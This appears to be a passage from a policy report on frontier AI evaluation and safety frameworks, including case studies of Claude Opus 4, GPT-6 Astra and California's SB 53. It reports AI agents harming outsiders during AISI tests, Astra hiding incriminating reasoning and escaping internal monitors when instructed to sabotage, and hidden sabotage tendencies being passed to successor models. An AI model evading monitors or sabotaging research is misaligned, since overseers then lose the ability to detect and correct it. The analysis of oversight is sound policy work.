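AISI also had to change its tests after agents harmed outsiders. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of the work. Some loss of realism is reasonable to protect outsiders, although a test without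 internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do.

Tests before release come too late to prevent some harms. By the time a company tests the version it plans to sell, earlier versions may have acted on real computers, helped staff write code or been exposed to theft. Capability tests can also increase the danger while they run, because evaluators remove the model's refusals and ask it to do its best at something harmful.

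### Safety checks before training continues

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by moving some safety decisions to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The long-term aim is a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make its arguments as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

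The documentation covers how OpenAI trains a model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

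The dissenting report is a good defence against accepting convenient results without checking them. But all these reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and the guidelines were still being put into practice when OpenAI published them. Capability tests are still necessary under this system, because a developer has to know roughly what a model can do before deciding how strongly to isolate it.

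AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) similarly warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to help companies develop better technical practices that could later become formal standards, but not to impose requirements.

Formal rules still focus on released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists insufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment among ten gaps in the country's framework.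 It adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to new models before release.

### Government access in the United States

The United States also relies on companies to give access voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework by early August. The tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

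Thirty days is long enough for many automated hacking tests. GPT-6.2 Astra typically completed AISI's hardest range in less than a day, so evaluators could repeat the test many times and still have time to study the transcripts. But 30 days is the maximum, and a company may have been using the model internally for much longer. Outsiders also can't judge how thorough the tests are. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was keeping the details secret (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

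On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

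The Anthropic case shows that a government can get a closed model off the market within days. But by then customers may depend on the model, and anyone who wanted to misuse it has had a chance to do so. If officials are prepared to force a withdrawal, a defined testing period before release would be fairer to the company and safer for the public.

### Mandatory waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that when a company has a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but his plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

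The proposal addresses a risk that a wait before release would not address. If a model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to sabotage research, the company could build that fault into the model's successor before any customer used the model. The proposed wait would give evaluators time to look for the fault. Sixty days would be just long enough for an eight-week trial if researchers had already recruited participants, and 90 days would leave about a month to analyse the results.

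A legal requirement would also ease competitive pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. If all companies have to wait, none gains an advantage by rushing its tests. When a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, as Astra did, the wait could also give maintainers time to fix them before criminals get similar tools.

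The wait probably sets research back by fewer days than it lasts, because researchers can keep using the older model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. During a 90-day wait, the company would do the work it could have done in 60 days with the new model, so it would fall 30 days behind. If the new model sped up research more, the setback would be larger, but checking the model first would also be more important.

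Developers outside the law's reach would not have to wait. If the wait delayed American companies by a full 90 days and open developers not at all, the best closed models would lose about half of their estimated 5.7-month lead in offensive hacking over GLM-5, an open model. Delaying release would also keep a useful model from people who defend networks or study diseases. Amodei's version largely avoids the second problem because it restricts how a company uses a model in its own research and need not delay release.

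If the wait applied only to a "much stronger" model, a developer might also try to avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, or by choosing a measure on which the improvement looked small. To prevent this, a regulator would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed a full wait, using several tests that the developer had not chosen. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Independent control of the tests would address part of that criticism, but a long delay would still be harder on small companies.

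A fixed waiting period does not ensure that the model is tested well. The company could grant access in the last week, or supply a version whose refusals hide its abilities. The period should therefore start only when evaluators have the right model and the access they need, and it should not end until they have reported. The evaluators would also need a deadline, or a slow report could block the model's release indefinitely.

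## How developers' safety frameworks act on the results

An evaluation is useful only if somebody acts on the result. Most leading AI developers have set out how they will do so in a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind started from much the same rule, but their current frameworks differ in how firmly they commit the company to acting on a result.

### The basic rule

If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before taking steps such as releasing the model or training it further. Some safeguards, like encryption and limits on staff access, make the model harder to steal. Others, like trained refusals, filters and identity checks, make it harder for users to get dangerous help.

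Developers also apply the rule when they can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, the safeguards are worth paying for when:

p × $1 billion > $20 million

The safeguards are worth applying whenever p is above 2%. In the earlier example of a badly set up test, a model that failed still had a 29% chance of having the dangerous ability, so its developer should apply them. If they cost $500 million, perhaps because training would have to stop for months, p would have to be above 50%, and the same test result would not justify them.

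According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company adopted this way of thinking in October 2024. Before then, staff ran tests they had specified in advance. Afterward, they had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic changed the rule because its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand, and a fixed test could miss a new danger. The new rule also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead.

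### Policies across the industry

METR proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. In the latest edition of its survey, from December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
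| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| An intention to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The last row is the most worrying, because a threshold does little good if weak testing keeps the score below it. Magic and xAI are the only two companies that have capability thresholds but don't say they intend to bring out their models' full abilities. They are also the two that METR singles out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold is easy to check, but a company can easily stay below it by testing half-heartedly.

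The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, though only six of the twelve cover the last. Cohere and NVIDIA pay more attention to problems in particular industries, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This condition is demanding because Meta's model may not meet it if a rival's model already offers the same help.

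METR's figures describe Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026. The rewrite made Anthropic's conditions for halting development much narrower, so the count of eight companies with such conditions is probably a little generous now.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

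| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" | One for each danger | "Tracked" and "critical" capability levels |
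| Main evidence | Capability evaluations and expert judgement | A report that weighs evaluations together with safeguards and other evidence | Early warning tests, followed by a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with extra approval in some cases | Internal governance bodies |
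| What follows | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards the company has planned, plus recommendations it does not promise to follow alone | Safeguards, until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be impossible with older tools, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, which keeps the framework practical but could exclude a serious danger because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities that don't yet meet every condition, including help with nuclear weapons, self-replication and undermining safeguards.

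Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which looks like a serious gap after the attacks of autumn 2026. Anthropic does have a usage policy for harms the framework leaves out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar thresholds for known biological weapons. Both companies consider whether a model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this is important because small increases can accumulate across releases. If each new model raised a beginner's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the chance would be about six times (1.2^10) what it was at the start.

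OpenAI and Anthropic would respond very differently to the same test results if those showed that a model could help experts create a new biological weapon. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and send governments recommendations for detecting such threats. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

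Google DeepMind's framework is more permissive about development than OpenAI's. For misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only before outsiders can use a model, not before internal use or further training. Measures against theft still apply during development. In April 2026 the company added tracked levels, which cover significant risks below the critical levels, and it applies its process to them proportionately.

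Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to give warning before a model reaches one. For example, if a critical level corresponded to a score of 60, and scores could rise by up to 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would be 45. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts analyse the risk and draw up a response. The response can include raising the threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. Raising it is sensible when better evidence shows that it was too cautious, but the option also gives a company under pressure an easy way to avoid doing more.

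All three frameworks take competitors' actions into account. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, in which case one more such model adds little risk. OpenAI's framework also has a provision on this added, or marginal, risk. At Anthropic, when an argument of this kind plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report behind the decision. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, even though the total risk is high. Anthropic is therefore right to require extra approval and an explanation.

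Each of these companies judges its own models. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the industry's frameworks as having "weak teeth". It found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who has authority to decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 revision, questions whether that framework amounts to much of a commitment, because OpenAI lists safeguards but mostly does not state how sure it must be that they work. This criticism is fair, since a rule that requires "sufficient" safeguards leaves the hardest question, what counts as sufficient, to whoever applies it.

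### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. Each level of model ability corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL), which set out the safeguards the company needed. If Anthropic could not provide those safeguards for a model, it would not train or deploy it. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later.

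In explaining the February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, Anthropic says it had hoped its commitments would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to make similar commitments. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It hoped governments would be helping by the time models needed protections that no single company could provide.

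Anthropic built better filters because its safety policy required them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of that policy's publication. California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks.

Other parts of the plan failed, and Anthropic gives three reasons for changing course. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, as its inconclusive biology tests showed. Anthropic applied safeguards when it was unsure, but uncertain results were a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Second, governments were moving slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections required at the highest levels. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, which considers the security needed to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model "currently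 not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to carry out only its own plans. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic reports publicly on whether it has met them.

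### From thresholds to Risk Reports

The main product of the new policy is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes the models' abilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report must also cover safeguards the company changed and roadmap goals it missed.

Anthropic's old policy required the company to add safeguards or stop if a model crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide after reading the whole analysis, in which evaluation results are only part of the evidence.

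A Risk Report is in some ways a better use of evaluations, because it can take account of attackers, defences, safeguards and the model's propensities, which a capability score leaves out. But it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether a company has weighed these factors properly than to check whether it has kept an if-then promise, which is fairly easy.

Anthropic has added some checks to make up for this. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can anonymously report violations of the policy. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. These experts see an almost complete text and publish their opinion, including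 on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic's policy still commits it to delaying its work in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it must wait until its own are as good.

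These commitments do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it has not promised one.

### The case against the rewrite

Critics object mainly to the loss of the promise to stop. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. Signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and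 the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The Future of Life Institute had already urged Anthropic in July to reverse part of the rewrite. In the same assessment, the institute called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and praised the company's evaluations for strong elicitation, so its objection was to how Anthropic acts on the results.

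Anthropic's best argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. A public promise was one of the few ways a developer could show that it would not reason this way.

The argument from ambiguity is weaker. Unclear results were a reason to be careful under the old policy, and Anthropic says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem only when the safeguards are very expensive, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests. The critics are therefore right that the rewrite removed a real constraint, though nobody can now find out whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise once that became very expensive.

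### Claude Opus 4: an unclear result and a cheap precaution

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Unlike with all its earlier models, it could not clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could do so.

The evidence included an uplift trial, described in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models. Participants spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had tentatively estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk.

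The model was well below that mark, but the averages were uncertain by about 13 percentage points each way. At the extremes, the improvement could have been as small as 1.3 times (50/38) or as large as 6.3 times (76/12). This range is rough, because both averages are unlikely to be off by so much at once, but the trial still could not confidently rule out a fivefold improvement. It also measured written plans, which the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed to be a poor guide to what beginners can complete in practice.

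Anthropic responded by adding filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and by tightening security against theft of the model. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unfiltered access, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for defeating the filters than through theft. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic will find it hard to persuade sceptics because it changed the standard days before it had to meet it.

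The trial's middling result was enough to defeat the argument that the model was safe, although it did not show that the model was dangerous. Acting on the result was practical because Anthropic could still sell the model with safeguards. Anthropic has been improving these safeguards ever since, but it never obtained the clear biological evidence that would have settled whether the model was dangerous.

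### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating

OpenAI faced a more consequential decision in August 2026. Its framework had no finished safety standard for a Critical model, because no model had ever reached that level. The framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified one.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert opinion that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began to isolate its test environments, restrict the model's network access and encrypt the stored copies. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development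 until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements and continued the rest. The framework could be read strictly as requiring a complete halt. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that the work it continued met the requirements.

OpenAI acknowledged that its security work that summer caused "great cost and delays" to its research. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from three teams now have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

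By 28 August, OpenAI was ready to resume the large training run it had paused. In an announcement on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The strongest evidence for the Critical rating was the model's successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's results were less decisive, as Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI rightly gave more weight to the successes.

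### What users could get from Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with several layers of protection. The model refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get through, OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about hacking or biology, and a separate model reads those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. Other software monitors the agent for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop it.

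Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. The company planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. The OpenAI system card reports that, when asked for a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with default access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The programme allows these demonstrations because defenders use them to find out which flaws are urgent. With Daybreak Blue, Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of hacking requests that go beyond the programme's purpose.

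Astra's ability to evade monitoring weakens its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes escaped the company's internal monitors. The monitoring in the released product also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes. A framework that rates hacking separately from other abilities can miss how one ability makes another harder to control. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring the company to show that its safeguards still work if a model with High or Critical abilities can undermine them.

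OpenAI released the model only 27 days after its first warning. It tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule the ability out, so the uncertain early result had far more practical effect than the confirmation of the rating on 1 September. By then the decision depended on tests of the safeguards, and outsiders can see only a public summary of the internal report on those tests. The framework made OpenAI act quickly on a bad result, but it let the company both write the standard for a Critical model and decide that it had met that standard.

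### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said in an amended securities filing that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

A threshold in Anthropic's policy can be met in either of two ways. The first is that AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise see. That rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate the company achieved before AI contributed much to the work. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even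 greater acceleration.

Because each year's gains multiply the last, doubling the rate of progress squares the gain made in a year. Suppose that in a normal year more computing and better algorithms each make training three times as powerful, for a combined factor of nine. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

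Five days before Anthropic's announcement, METR estimated that the company's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If the normal factor is nine a year, a speed-up of 1.3 would raise it to about 17 (9^1.3), and a speed-up of 3 would raise it to 729 (9^3).

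The estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, and the range extends far to either side. METR also measured something slightly different from Anthropic's threshold, which concerns capabilities as a whole. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and models have improved less on work that requires judgement. The observed evidence alone could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. However, it was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up was not yet twofold, and METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

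Acting on an expectation is sensible when the danger is faster research, because a company that waits for conclusive measurements may have a much stronger model before it finishes the analysis. But expectations are easier to adjust than test scores, and the company making the forecast benefits if it is favourable. In this case, Anthropic chose the less convenient answer.

The decision does not require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic must delay its work only in the two situations described earlier, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. Its plans for this level include ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own development work and systematic tests of how its models behave. A significantly redacted Risk Report on a model at this level now needs an outside review.

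The policy also does not fit the announcement very well. Outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the company met the threshold because of its overall speed and models that do not exist yet. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July, after the February rewrite, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The result would have been different under OpenAI's thresholds. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it acts as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. That is a fivefold acceleration, compared with Anthropic's twofold. Even the lower level, High, requires a model to help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI concluded that Astra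 fell short of High, partly because the model fixed only 78% of 41 real faults in the company's research experiments. The two verdicts don't show that Anthropic's models are more advanced, because Anthropic assessed how fast the company was progressing, while OpenAI assessed what a model could do.

Google DeepMind's framework explains why a developer might prefer the first question. For most dangers, an attacker might try harder than the testers did. But for AI research, Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into using its models than its own staff do, so the company's actual progress is good evidence. It plans to use both that evidence and tests.

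### California's SB 53

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes them a legal duty for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Under the main provision, which METR quotes, these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must explain how the developer defines its thresholds and assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

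The law lets each company choose its own thresholds, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its published rules. A false statement about catastrophic risk can also lead to a fine. This gives a framework some legal force, but it may encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment is hard to break. The maximum fine for one violation is also small. For the model in the earlier example, which would earn an extra $20 million a week, it is less than half a day of that revenue.

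The EU's code of practice gives companies somewhat less freedom. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company therefore can't keep using the same levels once its model has reached all of them.

A company's legally binding framework may not be its most ambitious one. Anthropic meets California's requirements through a separate compliance framework and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) likewise relies on its Frontier Governance Framework to meet them, while some practices in its main framework go beyond what the law requires. A regulator seeking to enforce a particular promise would first have to check which document contains it.

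SB 53 also uses training compute to identify the models it covers. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Unless later training or modifications take them over the threshold, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however high they score on tests of dangerous abilities.
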